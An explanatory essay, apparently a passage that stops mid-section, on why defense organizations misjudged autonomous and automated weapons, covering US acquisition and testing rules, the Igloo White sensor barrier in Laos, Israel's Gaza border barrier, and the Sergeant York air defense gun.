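# Why defense organizations have repeatedly misjudged what autonomous systems can do

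## What autonomy means in defense, and how such systems are bought and tested

Since the 1960s, armed forces have bought machines to do parts of a soldier's work, including sensors that stand in for sentries, air defense weapons that find their targets by computer, aircraft without pilots, and vehicles meant to steer themselves. Senior officials have often misjudged what these machines could do. Some spent large sums on systems that did far less than they expected, while others were slow to see the value of systems that later became ordinary equipment. These errors are hard to judge without knowing some of the vocabulary and the long process by which governments buy weapons, because that process determines what evidence officials have when they decide whether to approve a system.

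### Automation and autonomy

Automation means that a machine carries out a fixed task by set rules, in conditions its designers foresaw. A truck's cruise control, for example, works the throttle to hold the speed the driver sets. Autonomy means that a machine chooses its own actions toward a goal, in conditions its designers did not fully specify. A soldier could send an autonomous truck to a depot thirty kilometers away, over country nobody had mapped for it, and it would find its own way around a washed-out bridge.

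Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande draw the line in much the same place in *Defining Autonomy* (2026), a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The user gives the system a goal, and the system works out how to reach it. Applying this definition is harder. They write that nobody has yet fielded a drone with this kind of autonomy from end to end, and that Russia has come closest with the V2U. Later they write that Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine." Both statements can be true only if "autonomous" means something different in each.

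The official American definition depends on who selects the target. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets an operator has selected, though it may find, track and aim at them itself. An operator who picks out a particular formation of enemy tanks has selected a target, but a weapon sent to look for a certain model of tank selects its own target and is therefore autonomous.

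The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that these definitions rest mainly on the operator's role, not on technical sophistication. So a crude weapon can count as autonomous, while a sophisticated machine can fall outside the directive, as the imaginary truck does when it is unarmed. The label "autonomous" therefore doesn't indicate how well a weapon works. It is even less informative when used loosely, and according to Just Security, an online law and policy journal, people routinely confuse semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and fully autonomous weapons. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that.

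### From requirement to use

Suppose the US Army wants the driverless truck. Its officers first turn the idea into a requirement, a statement of how much the truck must carry, how fast and over what ground. The requirement matters a good deal, because everybody later measures the truck against it. The auditors behind GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) complain that programs fix their requirements years in advance and so risk delivering something already obsolete. (GAO is the Government Accountability Office, which audits programs for Congress and went by the name General Accounting Office until 2004.)

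A program then goes through a series of decisions that the Pentagon calls milestones. GAO's *Weapon Performance* (1986) describes how they worked in the 1980s. At the first, the Secretary of Defense approved a concept and set the thresholds that the program had to meet by the second. At the second, the Secretary authorized full-scale development, the stage at which a contractor builds and refines the actual design. At the third, the Secretary decided whether to start production, or left that decision to the head of the service if the program had met its thresholds. Today, Milestone B marks the start of development and Milestone C the start of production. An official called the milestone decision authority approves a written acquisition strategy at the major decision points. Since 2020 the system has had six separate routes, including a fast one, the middle tier of acquisition, for prototypes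 and equipment that the department hopes to finish within five years.

In June 2026, GAO argued that the department has an incentive to award very large development contracts and commit the funds quickly, before another program can claim them. GAO also argued that officials often count money spent as success.

The deciding official relies mostly on written documents. The developing agency runs, or at least manages, the specification tests and supplies the results. A separate test agency within the service, which is supposed to be independent of the developers, runs the operational tests and writes its own report. From 1973 Congress also received an annual summary of each major weapon's test results, called the Congressional Data Sheet.

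These papers did not always describe test problems openly. GAO's *Production Of Some Major Weapon Systems Began With Only Limited Operational Test* (1985) compared data sheets with the test reports behind them. The sheet on the Air Launched Cruise Missile called launches a partial success when the missiles had crashed. The following year GAO found that Army testers had not adequately explained a problem with a new rocket launcher's ammunition trailer, which tipped over when fully loaded and moving at normal speeds.

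By then Congress had created an official to check such reporting. A law of September 1983 established the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, a civilian who advises the Secretary of Defense and whose staff form the independent test office. Before the final decision to produce a weapon at more than a low rate, the Director must report to the Secretary and to the congressional committees that authorize and fund weapons on whether the operational tests were adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for troops. The first Director took office only in 1985. The office, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut back sharply in 2025, does not decide whether a weapon goes into production. When GAO proposed in 1986 that the services' own test agencies should recommend whether a weapon was ready for production, the department objected, and GAO conceded that the final decision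 rests with the Secretary.

An armed truck that chose its own targets would need two further approvals under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree. Before the weapon reaches troops, approval is needed again, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. This second group must verify that testers have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do to it. Some weapons are exempt, notably those that defend bases and crewed ships against incoming attacks under an operator's supervision, and the deputy secretary can waive the reviews when the military need is urgent. Once the weapon is in service, responsibility passes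 to commanders, who must use it in ways consistent with its design and testing.

### Demonstrations, specification tests and operational tests

The word "tested" can refer to quite different events. In a demonstration, organizers run a system under conditions they choose, to show that something is possible. The makers of an autonomous truck might run it around a course they know well, on a dry day, with an engineer aboard. Success shows that the truck can complete that course at least once under those conditions.

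A specification test, officially called a "development test," checks under controlled conditions whether a system meets the figures in its contract. If the contract requires the truck to stop for a 30-centimeter obstacle at 40 kilometers an hour, testers put a box of that height on a track and measure the braking.

In an operational test, ordinary troops try to do the mission with the system in realistic conditions. Soldiers from a transport company would run the trucks for weeks, at night and in mud, and repair them with their own tools while other soldiers played the enemy. Testers assess effectiveness, which is the ability to accomplish the mission where the system will serve, and suitability, which is whether a unit can keep the system available, maintained and supplied.

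The truck could do well on the course and the track and still fail with the transport company, even if nobody cheated. A sensor sharp enough to catch every 30-centimeter box may also stop the truck for every clump of tall grass, and the contract may not specify a false alarm rate. The engineers who kept the truck running during its demonstration will not be there to restart it. This kind of help has distorted real trials. When the Navy assessed how easily its crews could keep the F/A-18 fighter flying, it used contractor support, which made the results less realistic. GAO reviewed reports going back to 1970 and counted 32 cases in which testing had not adequately reproduced real operating conditions.

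Autonomy, almost by definition, widens the gap between passing a specification test and working in the field. A contract can set figures only for conditions that somebody thought of. Those include nearly everything cruise control will ever meet, so a specification test of it comes close to a full trial. An autonomous truck is useful because it can handle conditions nobody listed, and a test track with a box on it covers very few of those. The Pentagon's current rules partly reflect this. Testers of autonomous weapons must look for unanticipated behavior, and a weapon needs fresh approval if its algorithms, surroundings, targets or likely enemy countermeasures change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. Even an operational test covers only a sample of conditions, because a friendly unit plays the enemy within limits of time, money and safety.

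### Concurrency and technology readiness

Concurrency means starting production before development and testing are finished. Pentagon policy encouraged it in the 1980s because it saves time. The risk is that by the time testers find a fault, it is already built into weapons coming off the production line.

GAO's 1985 audit covered five concurrent programs. All five began production without the operational test results most important for judging performance, although their plans had called for those results first. One was the Sergeant York air defense gun, which the Pentagon canceled that year after spending more than a billion dollars on it. Another was the F/A-18, which needed expensive refitting after later tests exposed problems. The Defense Department replied that cost and urgency had justified going ahead, and that it had nearly always kept early production small enough for test results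 to influence the decision on full production. That is a reasonable defense of concurrency in principle, but the practice was not exceptional. GAO reviewed reports since 1970 and found 41 cases in which officials approved production before operational testing had started or finished.

Technology readiness levels are meant to catch the problem earlier by grading a technology's maturity on a nine-level scale before a program depends on it. At level 1, scientists have observed the basic principles, and at level 3 they have shown in a laboratory that the critical parts of the idea can work. Level 6 requires demonstrating a representative prototype in a high-fidelity laboratory or a simulated operational setting, and level 7 requires demonstrating a prototype of the real system in a real operational environment. Level 8 means the finished system has passed its tests, typically specification tests.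 Level 9 means it has worked under mission conditions, such as those of an operational test. A technology may therefore still be two or three steps below level 9 after a successful demonstration.

In product development, GAO generally treats level 7 as the threshold of maturity, with an allowance for satellites, which are hard to test in space. By that standard, 18 of the 40 programs that entered the Pentagon's fast route between 2018 and 2025 did so with immature technologies, some at level 3 or 4. The F-15EX fighter entered with its critical technologies at level 7 or higher and reached full-rate production within five years. It is only one aircraft, and a new version of an old design, but GAO found that other programs with mature technology also tended to do better at delivering something usable. Eleven other programs skipped the grading and entered without having identified which technologies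 were critical, and the Army's XM30 infantry vehicle did not identify its own until seven years after it joined.

### How late and how costly weapons usually are

Failures of autonomous systems are less unusual when compared with the record of weapons programs in general. GAO's 2026 assessment covers 104 of the Pentagon's most expensive programs, together worth more than $2.4 trillion. Of the 72 major programs with usable cost data, 46 reported higher costs than the year before, 16 lower costs and 10 no change. The increases totaled about $122 billion and the decreases about $47 billion.

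The title of Peck's (2026) Defense News article on the assessment, *Pentagon's top new weapons programs are 12 years behind schedule*, is wrong. The 12 years are the whole expected time from the start of a program to its first usable capability, which GAO calls cycle time. The 43 major programs that had already reached that point took 132 months on average, or 11 years, and another 17 that had not yet reached it were expected to take 149 months. The typical delay is much shorter. HSToday, a homeland security news site, reported from an earlier GAO assessment that the time needed to deliver a first capability had grown by 30 percent, an average delay of more than two years.

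The 12-year average probably understates how long the programs take. It leaves out six that have missed their dates and not yet set new ones. Eight others postponed tests or production decisions in the past year without officially moving the final date by more than a year, and GAO doubts that such programs will meet their dates.

None of this is specific to autonomy. The three programs that GAO lists as canceled or close to it in 2026 were a crewed light armored vehicle, a frigate, and the ground control system for GPS satellites, on which the Air Force had spent more than 13 years and $7 billion. A driverless truck that arrives two years late and over budget has therefore done about as well as other defense programs, and its lateness is weak evidence that anyone misunderstood what machines can do. The comparison is limited because GAO's list consists of very expensive programs, and many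 drones are small and cheap.

### What counts as a misjudgment

Judgments about autonomous systems have to be based on evidence of what they can do. A misjudgment is a belief about what a system can do that the evidence available at the time did not support. Leaders can overrate a system, believing that an autonomous truck can cross a forest when its test reports show it stuck at the tree line. They can underrate it, and keep assigning drivers to a route that the truck has handled safely for a year. Or they can be right that it works but wrong about the conditions, as when they send it into mud because it did well on paved roads.

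Identifying such errors requires knowing what the responsible people believed, what evidence existed at the time, who disagreed, and what happened. The outcome alone is not enough, because how well a decision turns out does not always reflect how sound it was. Early dissent is useful mainly as a sign that people at the time could have read the evidence differently, though a dissenter may also have been right by luck, or for reasons of budget and rivalry that had little to do with the machine.

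Evidence can exist in an organization without reaching the person who decides. A member of Congress who read that a cruise missile launch had been a partial success had no reason to suspect a crash, so the misjudgment was more the organization's than the reader's. Surviving records are also biased toward overrated systems, which leave behind contracts, test reports and audits. An underrated system may never become a program, which leaves GAO with nothing to audit.

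## Two automated barriers: the Ho Chi Minh Trail and the Gaza border

Watching a border is an obvious job for a machine because the work is dull and constant, and the rule is simply to raise an alarm when something moves. The United States built a system to do this along the supply routes through Laos in 1967, and Israel completed a more advanced one around Gaza in 2021. Both were automated rather than autonomous, because the sensors and computers did fixed tasks and people decided when to fire. Both also did much of what their engineers had designed them to do, which makes the leaders' mistakes harder to identify.

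### The scientists' proposal

By early 1966 Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense, had lost confidence in the bombing of North Vietnam. Men and supplies were still reaching the war in the south along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, a network of roads and paths through the jungle of southern Laos. In January Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor who advised the Pentagon part-time, suggested a 160-mile barrier of mines, barbed wire and strong points across Vietnam and Laos. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004), the Joint Chiefs of Staff replied that clearing and securing the ground would take six or seven divisions, and that the barrier could take 48 months to finish. The senior commanders in the Pacific also opposed it.

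McNamara then asked the Jasons, a group of university scientists who did short studies for the Pentagon, whether a barrier was feasible. Forty-seven of them worked on it that summer with 20 analysts from a think tank, and they reported on 30 August. For Laos they proposed a barrier that needed no garrison. Aircraft would scatter thousands of tiny mines that made a noise when a boot or tire set them off, according to *The War against Trucks* (Nalty, 2005), an official Air Force history. Sensors would pick up the noise, and relay aircraft would pass the signal to a control center, which would send bombers. The scientists thought the military could build all this from "currently available or nearly available components" and perhaps install it within about a year.

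McNamara had largely decided already. He had given the Army money for research before the study began, and on 15 September, without waiting for the Joint Chiefs to comment on the study, he appointed a general to build the barrier. The Chiefs later endorsed the barrier, provided that it did not take money from more important projects. Admiral Sharp, who commanded US forces in the Pacific, remained opposed. General Westmoreland, the commander in Vietnam, thought the plan "highly theoretical," and wrote in his memoirs that no fence would be foolproof "without men to cover it by fire."

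The system began operating on 1 December 1967, only a month later than the scientists had estimated, according to Caine's *Igloo White* (1970), a secret report that the Air Force compiled during the war. Their expectations for the parts were less accurate. The early sensors were mostly existing equipment, including Navy submarine-tracking buoys that engineers had fitted with microphones. Many sensors broke when they hit the ground, others sent unreliable signals, and their batteries ran down sooner than expected. By July 1968 the mines had proved fairly useless.

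The commanders were right about the part of the barrier that needed troops. Marines began building it across South Vietnam in the summer of 1967, with men they could hardly spare, and the Pentagon later canceled it. The commanders' objection was weaker when applied to the sensors in Laos, and it was only partly technical. Nalty connects Sharp's view to Westmoreland's preferred strategy of wearing the enemy down with mobility and firepower.

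### From sensor to air strike

The Laos system, known as Igloo White, ran from late 1967 to 1973. Aircraft dropped sensors along the roads in strings of five or six, so that at least three in each string would survive the fall. Some hung in the trees by their parachutes and picked up the sound of engines and voices. Others stuck in the ground and registered the vibration of trucks and footsteps.

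Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the network had about 20,000 sensors. That figure is presumably a running total, since the batteries lasted only a few weeks and Nalty counts just over 800 acoustic and seismic sensors in the field during the 1970–71 dry season.

The signals were too weak to reach a ground station, so aircraft circled over the trail day and night to relay them to a center at Nakhon Phanom in Thailand. There, two IBM 360-65 computers, the most powerful then available, matched each signal to the location of its sensor. When a convoy set off a string of sensors one after another, analysts could work out its direction and speed.

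In late 1969 the Air Force tried using this information to bomb trucks that the pilots could not see. Two officers watched a map of the road on their screens, where a line called the "worm" moved at the convoy's computed speed. They chose a point ahead of it and told the aircraft when the trucks would get there. The lead jet found the point by radio navigation, and the formation covered an area about 3,000 feet long with small bombs.

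Detection worked fairly well once the early faults were fixed. At first the system lost 40 to 60 percent of the data between the sensors and the center, but by early 1969 it lost only about 17 percent. Caine cites an Air Force study in which the sensor-based truck counts came close to those of airborne observers. During the siege of the Marine base at Khe Sanh in early 1968, the sensors tracked the enemy so well that even the Marines, who had disliked the barrier, praised them. That success probably raised expectations for Laos, although Khe Sanh was a small area with artillery already in range.

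The sensors led aircraft to only a minority of the moving trucks they attacked. In the first dry-season campaign, in 1968–69, the sensors located about 15 percent of the trucks that aircraft struck. The most effective weapon against trucks was the AC-130, a transport plane fitted with guns, and its crews mostly found their own targets with infrared and low-light television.

### False alarms and countermeasures

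Wind, thunder, rain, earth tremors and animals, particularly frogs, all set off the seismic sensors. Analysts dealt with these false alarms by comparing the sensors in a string, since frogs rarely set off five in order at the speed of a truck. Where there was a microphone nearby, they also listened.

Deception was harder to deal with, and the scientists had warned of it in 1966. North Vietnamese soldiers destroyed sensors, drove animals up the trail, and hung buckets of urine in the trees to fool a device that detected people chemically. General Dinh Duc Thieu, who ran North Vietnam's military logistics, said his men believed they could tell a sensor drop from a bombing run because the plane dived less steeply and what it dropped seemed to take longer to reach the ground. Once they knew roughly where a sensor had landed, they could remove it, avoid it, or perhaps play a recording of trucks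 near it.

New roads undermined the system more than any of these tricks. Even at the peak of the bombing, the North Vietnamese built a mile or two of road a day. Aircraft could only drop sensors along roads that American intelligence had already found, so the system did not count traffic on the others.

### Counting trucks

Seventh Air Force, which ran the air war, measured success mainly by the number of trucks it destroyed or damaged. It reported 6,000 in the dry season of 1968–69, 10,000 in the next and 20,000 in 1970–71. Staff of a Senate foreign relations subcommittee wrote in April 1971 that most US officials, including Air Force officers, reduced these totals by about 30 percent. The Central Intelligence Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency used a formula that reduced them by 75 percent.

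| Dry season | Claimed by Seventh Air Force | After a 30 percent discount | After a 75 percent discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968–69 | 6,000 | 4,200 | 1,500 |
| 1969–70 | 10,000 | 7,000 | 2,500 |
| 1970–71 | 20,000 | 14,000 | 5,000 |

In 1971 an official could believe that the last campaign had hit 5,000, 14,000 or 20,000 trucks, depending on whom he trusted. Air & Space Forces Magazine calls the 75 percent discount arbitrary, and the 30 percent discount looks like a rule of thumb. Even if an official applied either discount to each year's count, the bombing still appeared more than three times as effective as two years earlier.

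The Senate staff also doubted the claims because the total for the last year greatly exceeded the number of trucks that the embassy believed to be in all of North Vietnam. North Vietnam's truck imports could explain some of the excess, as could damaged trucks that were repaired and hit again. But the claims are still hard to accept. Analysts at Nakhon Phanom estimated that about 3,375 trucks were working in southern Laos at any given time. Seventh Air Force claimed to have destroyed or damaged 20,926 trucks in 1970–71, about six times that number, in less than seven months, yet the fleet kept operating throughout.

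The claims were hard to check directly. AC-130 crews, who received credit for more than 12,000 of the trucks, tried to film their attacks, but fires and explosions blinded the cameras. Interpreters who studied the tapes could confirm at most half of the reported hits, and a hit did not necessarily destroy the truck. Sensor-directed strikes were even harder to assess. Caine found that by mid-January 1970, nobody had observed the results of 64 percent of the attacks by one type of team. Crews could also underreport damage. After 23 sensor-directed attacks on one night, they reported four fires and a silenced gun, but later photographs showed 19 wrecked trucks, which no one could tie to particular strikes.

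Officers who had taken part disagreed afterwards about the counts of destroyed trucks. Colonel William Fairbrother, who commanded a special operations wing, insisted that his crews had destroyed the trucks they claimed, because they counted only trucks that exploded or burned. Lieutenant Colonel Vaughn Gallacher, who had worked in an air control center, called the totals "impossible to prove."

The best defense of the figures comes from Eduard Mark, an Air Force historian. He found that the number of trucks the Air Force claimed to have destroyed in Laos roughly matched the number North Vietnam imported from its allies. If the claims had been wildly inflated, the two numbers should have diverged. Mark thought this left the claims plausible enough to discuss, but did not prove them.

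His comparison also covers only trucks destroyed, while the disputed totals included damaged ones. After a revision, the 1970–71 figure was about 11,000 destroyed and 8,200 damaged. Even 11,000 is high compared with Nalty's estimate that fewer than 6,000 trucks were imported each year from 1968 to 1970, although orders rose in 1971. Nalty adds that the later imports were more likely meant to prepare for an offensive than to replace losses. Mark's argument is therefore stronger evidence against the 75 percent discount than for the figure of 20,000.

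Trucks mattered only because of their cargo, and estimates of how much of it got through were even further apart. Seventh Air Force reported that only 11.7 percent of the 60,158 tons entering Laos in the 1970–71 season had got through. General Momyer, one of its former commanders, later put the share at about a quarter. Thomas Thayer, a Pentagon analyst looking at the war as a whole, thought that more than two-thirds of the cargo that started down the trail reached the battlefield. The official estimate was itself based on disputed numbers. Analysts multiplied the trucks that the sensors counted by three or four tons each, then subtracted cargo for every truck that pilots claimed. If pilots claimed too many trucks, the estimate of supplies getting through fell, and the campaign looked better on both measures.

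On 30 March 1972 North Vietnam invaded South Vietnam with several hundred tanks, many of which had come down the trail almost entirely undetected. C. V. Sturdevant, an analyst at Pacific Air Forces headquarters, told his commander in May that "everyone now recognizes that our estimates were in error." He blamed the assumption that the sensors covered the whole road network rather than the sensors themselves.

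Herman Gilster, another wartime analyst, suggested that North Vietnam might have attacked because the bombing was shrinking its stockpiles. That is possible, but by his account, too, enough supplies had arrived to start a major offensive. Nalty concludes that the campaign changed only the timing of North Vietnam's operations. The surveillance equipment had cost $1.68 billion, the guided bombs and aircraft modifications had cost another $450 million, and running the system had cost about $200 million a year.

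The evidence available in 1971 supported the belief that the sensors could find trucks on roads the Americans knew about, but not that the bombing was stopping most of the supplies.

### The Gaza barrier

The Israeli barrier is about 40 miles long and 20 feet high, with a concrete wall deep underground to block tunnels. According to *Failure at the Fence*, a PBS documentary made with the Washington Post, towers carried cameras, radar and infrared sensors, and balloons held up cameras with a 360-degree view. Other towers, spaced every few hundred yards, each had a .50-caliber machine gun that soldiers in a control room could fire remotely. Rotem Horowitz, who watched the screens for two years, said that operators had to see a weapon and a threat before shooting at anyone. Usually they fired near people who approached the fence, to scare them off.

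Israeli leaders described the barrier as close to a guarantee. When Israel finished the upgrade in December 2021, Defense Minister Benny Gantz said it placed "a wall of iron, concrete and sensors" between Hamas and the residents of southern Israel. Brigadier General Eran Ophir, who led the project, said the upper fence "prevents overground infiltration."

Other people who knew the barrier describe a much more limited system. Dany Tirza, the former head of the army's fence administration, told PBS that it could stop two or three people from crossing but was not built to stop an army. The Jerusalem Post, reporting an investigation by the Israeli broadcaster N12, quotes an unnamed senior officer who said the fence was only supposed to delay attackers for 15 minutes and could not withstand explosives or even a tractor. Another officer said that two robots patrolled the barrier when journalists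 visited and otherwise did nothing. Anonymous officials have reasons to shift blame after a disaster, but the budget supports their account. The project grew out of the 2014 war, when Hamas used tunnels, and only 122 million of its roughly 5 billion shekels went to the fence above ground.

On 7 October 2023 Hamas attacked above ground. At about 6:30 in the morning it began firing thousands of rockets, and under their cover its fighters carried out what they call in their videos the "blinding plan." Drones dropped explosives on surveillance towers and on at least two of the remote-controlled guns. Other fighters used rocket-propelled grenades and rifles, and blew holes in the fence or drove bulldozers through it. By about 6:40 the barrier had largely collapsed, with breaches in around 30 places. At least one gun still worked, as video from near Kissufim shows it firing at approaching fighters.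 The attackers killed about 1,200 people and took about 240 hostages.

The army later published the results of some of its inquiries. According to Israel National News' *IDF lookouts*, the inquiry into intelligence collection found that the control room at Nahal Oz stood where Hamas could see it and gather information on it. Only three of the five surveillance balloons in the region were working. Other reports give different counts. PBS reports that three of seven balloons were out of service, while Globes' *Israel's defense undone by reliance on technology* reports that all three had been down for weeks, with repairs postponed until after the holidays. The sources agree that part of the system was broken before the attack.

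A separate army inquiry, into the battle at Kibbutz Nirim, examined the buffer zone in front of the fence, which Palestinians could not enter. According to Ynet's *Shrinking Gaza buffer zone let terror through*, ceasefire agreements over the previous decade had narrowed it from a kilometer to 100 meters. That left less time between an alarm and a breach, however good the sensors were.

### Technology, intelligence and troops

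The technology explains only part of the failure at the Gaza border. The balloons failed because of poor maintenance, and the gun towers were vulnerable to cheap drones. The command network had a design fault because, according to Tirza, the whole area depended on one control system. After Hamas cut it, helicopters arrived but could not shoot, since nobody on the ground could tell them which people were Israelis. The Defense Ministry says that the fence itself met its requirement, which was to stop infiltration and not a mass breach with explosives, and that the underground wall disrupted more than 30 tunnels. If so, much of the barrier would have passed a specification test, and leaders were wrong mainly about the conditions in which it would work.

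The intelligence failure came from a mistaken assumption about Hamas's intentions, which better equipment on the barrier would not have corrected. Military intelligence reportedly obtained Hamas's detailed invasion plan in 2018, and the plan described thousands of fighters crossing above ground. Hamas also posted training videos of its men attacking mock Israeli compounds. Michael Milshtein, a former head of the Palestinian department in military intelligence, said that analysts regarded all this as training or theory. According to The Irish Times (2025), the prevailing assumption was that Hamas was deterred and did not want a conflict. When the division received an alert several hours before the attack, it told the control rooms to scan suspicious structures and told infantry not to approach the fence.

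There were also too few forces ready to fight. Only 14 tanks had crews that morning, and some of those tanks did not work. Five months earlier, an order to save money had reduced how far tanks and armored carriers could drive. A fence that delays attackers for 15 minutes is useful only if troops can arrive within that time. Westmoreland had said more or less the same about the barrier in Vietnam. At Kibbutz Erez, eight armed residents with little ammunition fought 20 to 30 attackers for about three hours and kept them out. This is only one case, and Hamas may have put less effort into attacking Erez than other places, but it suggests that a modest number of alert defenders, already in position, could have changed the result elsewhere.

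Confidence in the barrier may have made the other two failures worse. The army's former chief engineering officer, who investigated the collapse, compared the barrier to the Maginot Line, the French border fortifications of the 1930s, and said that a long and expensive project "creates excessive confidence." The Times of Israel's *Years of subterfuge, high-tech barrier paralyzed* likewise blames over-reliance on remote surveillance and weapons. It is harder to show that overconfidence explains why so few tanks were ready. The army attributes the shortage to operational limits and tight budgets, which could have caused it even without overconfidence in the barrier.

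### What commanders could see

In both cases the commanders had plenty of information, but most of it came from the system they were trying to judge. Seventh Air Force had sensor signals every night and pilots' claims every morning. The control rooms in Israel had live pictures, and for years their staff had seen people approach the fence, hear a few shots and leave. That was good evidence that the barrier deterred individuals, but almost no evidence of how it would perform against a mass assault, because there had not been one. A long quiet period could mean that Hamas was deterred, or that it was still preparing. Patriot missile crews faced a similar problem, since the "probable kill" signal on their screens did not prove that the target was destroyed.

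The two cases differ in how much independent evidence there was. In Laos there was a good deal, including the gunship tapes and reports from CIA agents that the bombing only occasionally inconvenienced communist forces in the south. Seventh Air Force tightened its rules for claiming trucks, but that removed only about 1,500 from the 1970–71 total.

Langotsky, an adviser on tunnel warfare, suggested a rough operational test of the Gaza barrier, in which a team would play Hamas and work out how to breach the wall. He does not think anyone carried it out. But Hamas tested the fence with motorcycles, small bridges and explosives in the weeks before the attack. A week before the attack, its men blew up a beam that was critical to the structure, and according to N12 the army did not respond.

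## The Sergeant York air defense gun, 1977–1985

The Sergeant York, also called DIVAD for "division air defense," was an antiaircraft gun on the body of a tank. The US Army wanted it to travel with armored units and protect them from Soviet helicopters and attack planes. The Army started the program in February 1977 and planned to buy 614 guns for about $4 billion to replace the older Vulcan gun. The Sergeant York never went to war, so nearly everything known about how well it worked comes from tests.

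### What the radar and computer had to do

Two Army requirements led to much of the gun's automation, according to Stars and Stripes (1985), a newspaper for American troops. The gun had to shoot farther than the Vulcan, which required bigger shells and therefore slower fire, about 600 rounds a minute compared with up to 3,000. It also had to work in all weather, including when a gunner could not see well enough to aim by eye. So the designers added radar to track the aircraft, a laser to measure its distance, and a computer to predict its course and correct the aim. By several estimates, these controls added as much as $2 million to the cost of each gun, which reached $6.5 million.

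*Human Factors Performance Data for Future Forward Area Air Defense Systems (FAADS)* (Babbitt, Seven and Muckler, 1989), a study for the Army Research Institute, describes how the gun worked at its most automatic setting. The radar searched for aircraft, the computer sorted them into airplanes and helicopters, and an electronic signal checked whether each one was friendly. The computer then swung the turret toward the most dangerous target in range, calculated how far ahead of it to aim, and chose the type of shell. The crew only had to pull the trigger when a firing symbol stopped blinking and stayed lit.

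The Sergeant York was still automation, because it ranked targets by rules its designers had fixed and a soldier decided whether to fire. But it went further than the sensors in Laos, since it selected the target and aimed at it.

### Proven parts and few overseers

The Army knew that buying the gun so quickly was riskier than usual, so it tried to limit the risk by requiring the contractors to use parts that already worked. The winning design combined the body of an M48 tank, Swedish 40 mm guns and a radar adapted from the F-16 fighter. The main job left was to make them work together. On the technology readiness scale, each part had probably reached the top level in its original role, but the combination was somewhere near the bottom. The radar, designed for a fighter, now had to pick out a helicopter hovering in front of trees and hills, and officials who knew the test results told Stars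 and Stripes that the software was never able to do this.

GAO's *Sergeant York* (1986) gives the fullest account of how the Army bought the gun. Ford Aerospace and General Dynamics spent 29 months building competing prototypes with very little Army supervision. Officials visited each company for a two-day review every quarter and otherwise relied on the companies' own reports. They also restricted access to design information, partly to keep each competitor's secrets from the other. The Army set 12 firm requirements and let the companies trade away any of 43 others to save money. Ford, for example, left out night vision.

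Some participants later thought the arrangement had gone too far. Charles Bernard, the Pentagon's director of land warfare programs, recalled that in 1978 the Army's own program manager could not tell him how the gun was progressing. Bernard was not a neutral witness, because he had wanted a missile instead. But GAO also found that the arrangement kept basic information from the people who had to approve the gun's funding.

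The Army planned to have the first units ready in six and a half years, and it saved time mainly by putting off tests. It planned to start production before testing the gun in cold weather, measuring its durability in battlefield conditions, or finding out whether ordinary soldiers could maintain it.

The contract that Ford won in May 1981 made delay expensive. It gave the Army three options to buy guns at fixed prices, for 50, 96 and 130 guns, at one-year intervals from May 1982. The options came due on set dates, and the gun did not have to pass any test first. If officials had developed doubts in the spring of 1983 and waited a year for better evidence, they would have lost a price that Ford had offered while competing with General Dynamics, and would have had to negotiate a new one with Ford as the only supplier. That loss was certain and easy to calculate, but nobody could put a figure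 on the benefit of waiting.

The Army used the first two options, buying 146 guns in all. GAO called the fairly stable costs a significant achievement but also found that officials had given the favorable prices too much weight.

### The first tests

In January 1980 GAO suggested developing both the Ford and General Dynamics prototypes further before choosing between them. The Pentagon declined, partly because Army engineers expected the two to be about equally durable. The prototypes that arrived that year were so unfinished that the Army canceled a planned 30-day demonstration. According to *Why DIVAD Wouldn't Die*, a highly critical 1984 article in Washington Monthly, General Dynamics then scored 19 hits in the shooting competition and Ford only nine, none of them on an airplane. The magazine suspected that Ford's retired generals and its financial trouble had helped it win. GAO questioned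 the decision to choose so early, but not the Army's preference for Ford.

A follow-up test, which ended in January 1982, was supposed to confirm that Ford had corrected the faults. Connor (1984), a GAO official, told a Senate committee that it indicated Ford had not. In February 1982, GAO warned in *Tests and Evaluations Still in Progress Should Indicate Division Air Defense Gun's Potential Effectiveness* that nobody could yet assess the gun reliably. Officials approved production in May anyway, on the grounds that the gun had met most of its performance requirements and was making enough progress.

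The Army's testers then tried three times to show that the prototype was ready for a seven-month reliability and durability test, but gave up because it was not fit to test. Pentagon officials said that some of its parts were nearly worn out from constant testing and that the production model would have features the prototype lacked. The contractor and the Army's project manager ran a smaller test together. GAO's *The Army Should Confirm Sergeant York Defense Gun's Reliability and Maintainability* noted that Army agencies independent of the project manager normally ran such tests.

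Connor gave the Senate one example of how little the testing had covered. To show that the gun was durable and reliable, testers had planned to fire 15,000 rounds and drive 4,000 miles. They ran out of time after firing about 3,600 rounds, and repeated parts failures held the driving to less than 300 miles. The Congressional Data Sheet, the Pentagon's annual summary for Congress, reported only that testers had carried out fewer events than planned. That was accurate, but a reader could easily have blamed the schedule for the missed mileage, which was mainly due to the parts failures.

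### The limited test of 1984

Ford delivered the first production gun in March 1984, five months late. The Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering told the Army not to use the third contract option until it had solid test results, and the Army arranged a five-day trial with three guns at Fort Bliss, Texas, that July.

The Army's testers reported that the gun hit moving targets and could track several aircraft at once, even with some electronic jamming. But they also reported that it had trouble keeping up with tanks, did worse against jamming at longer distances, and was unreliable. GAO later judged the trial inconclusive because the conditions were not realistic enough and there were too few results to be statistically meaningful.

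The accusation that the Army rigged the sensors comes from this trial. Washington Monthly reported that testers fitted a helicopter drone with lenses that reflect radar strongly, so the gun could find it more easily. They started with one lens and went up to four before the gun scored a hit. According to the magazine, Army officers did not deny using the lenses, and explained that Soviet attack helicopters were bigger than the drone and would reflect more radar. It is therefore well established that testers altered the target in a way that helped the gun. It is much less certain that they made the drone reflect more radar than a Soviet helicopter would. The only evidence is an unnamed Pentagon radar expert's claim that the lenses reflected many times more than necessary, and the exact results were classified.

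The magazine also wrote that there was no jamming and no other aircraft nearby, which conflicts with Connor's testimony. The magazine may have been describing only the live firing.

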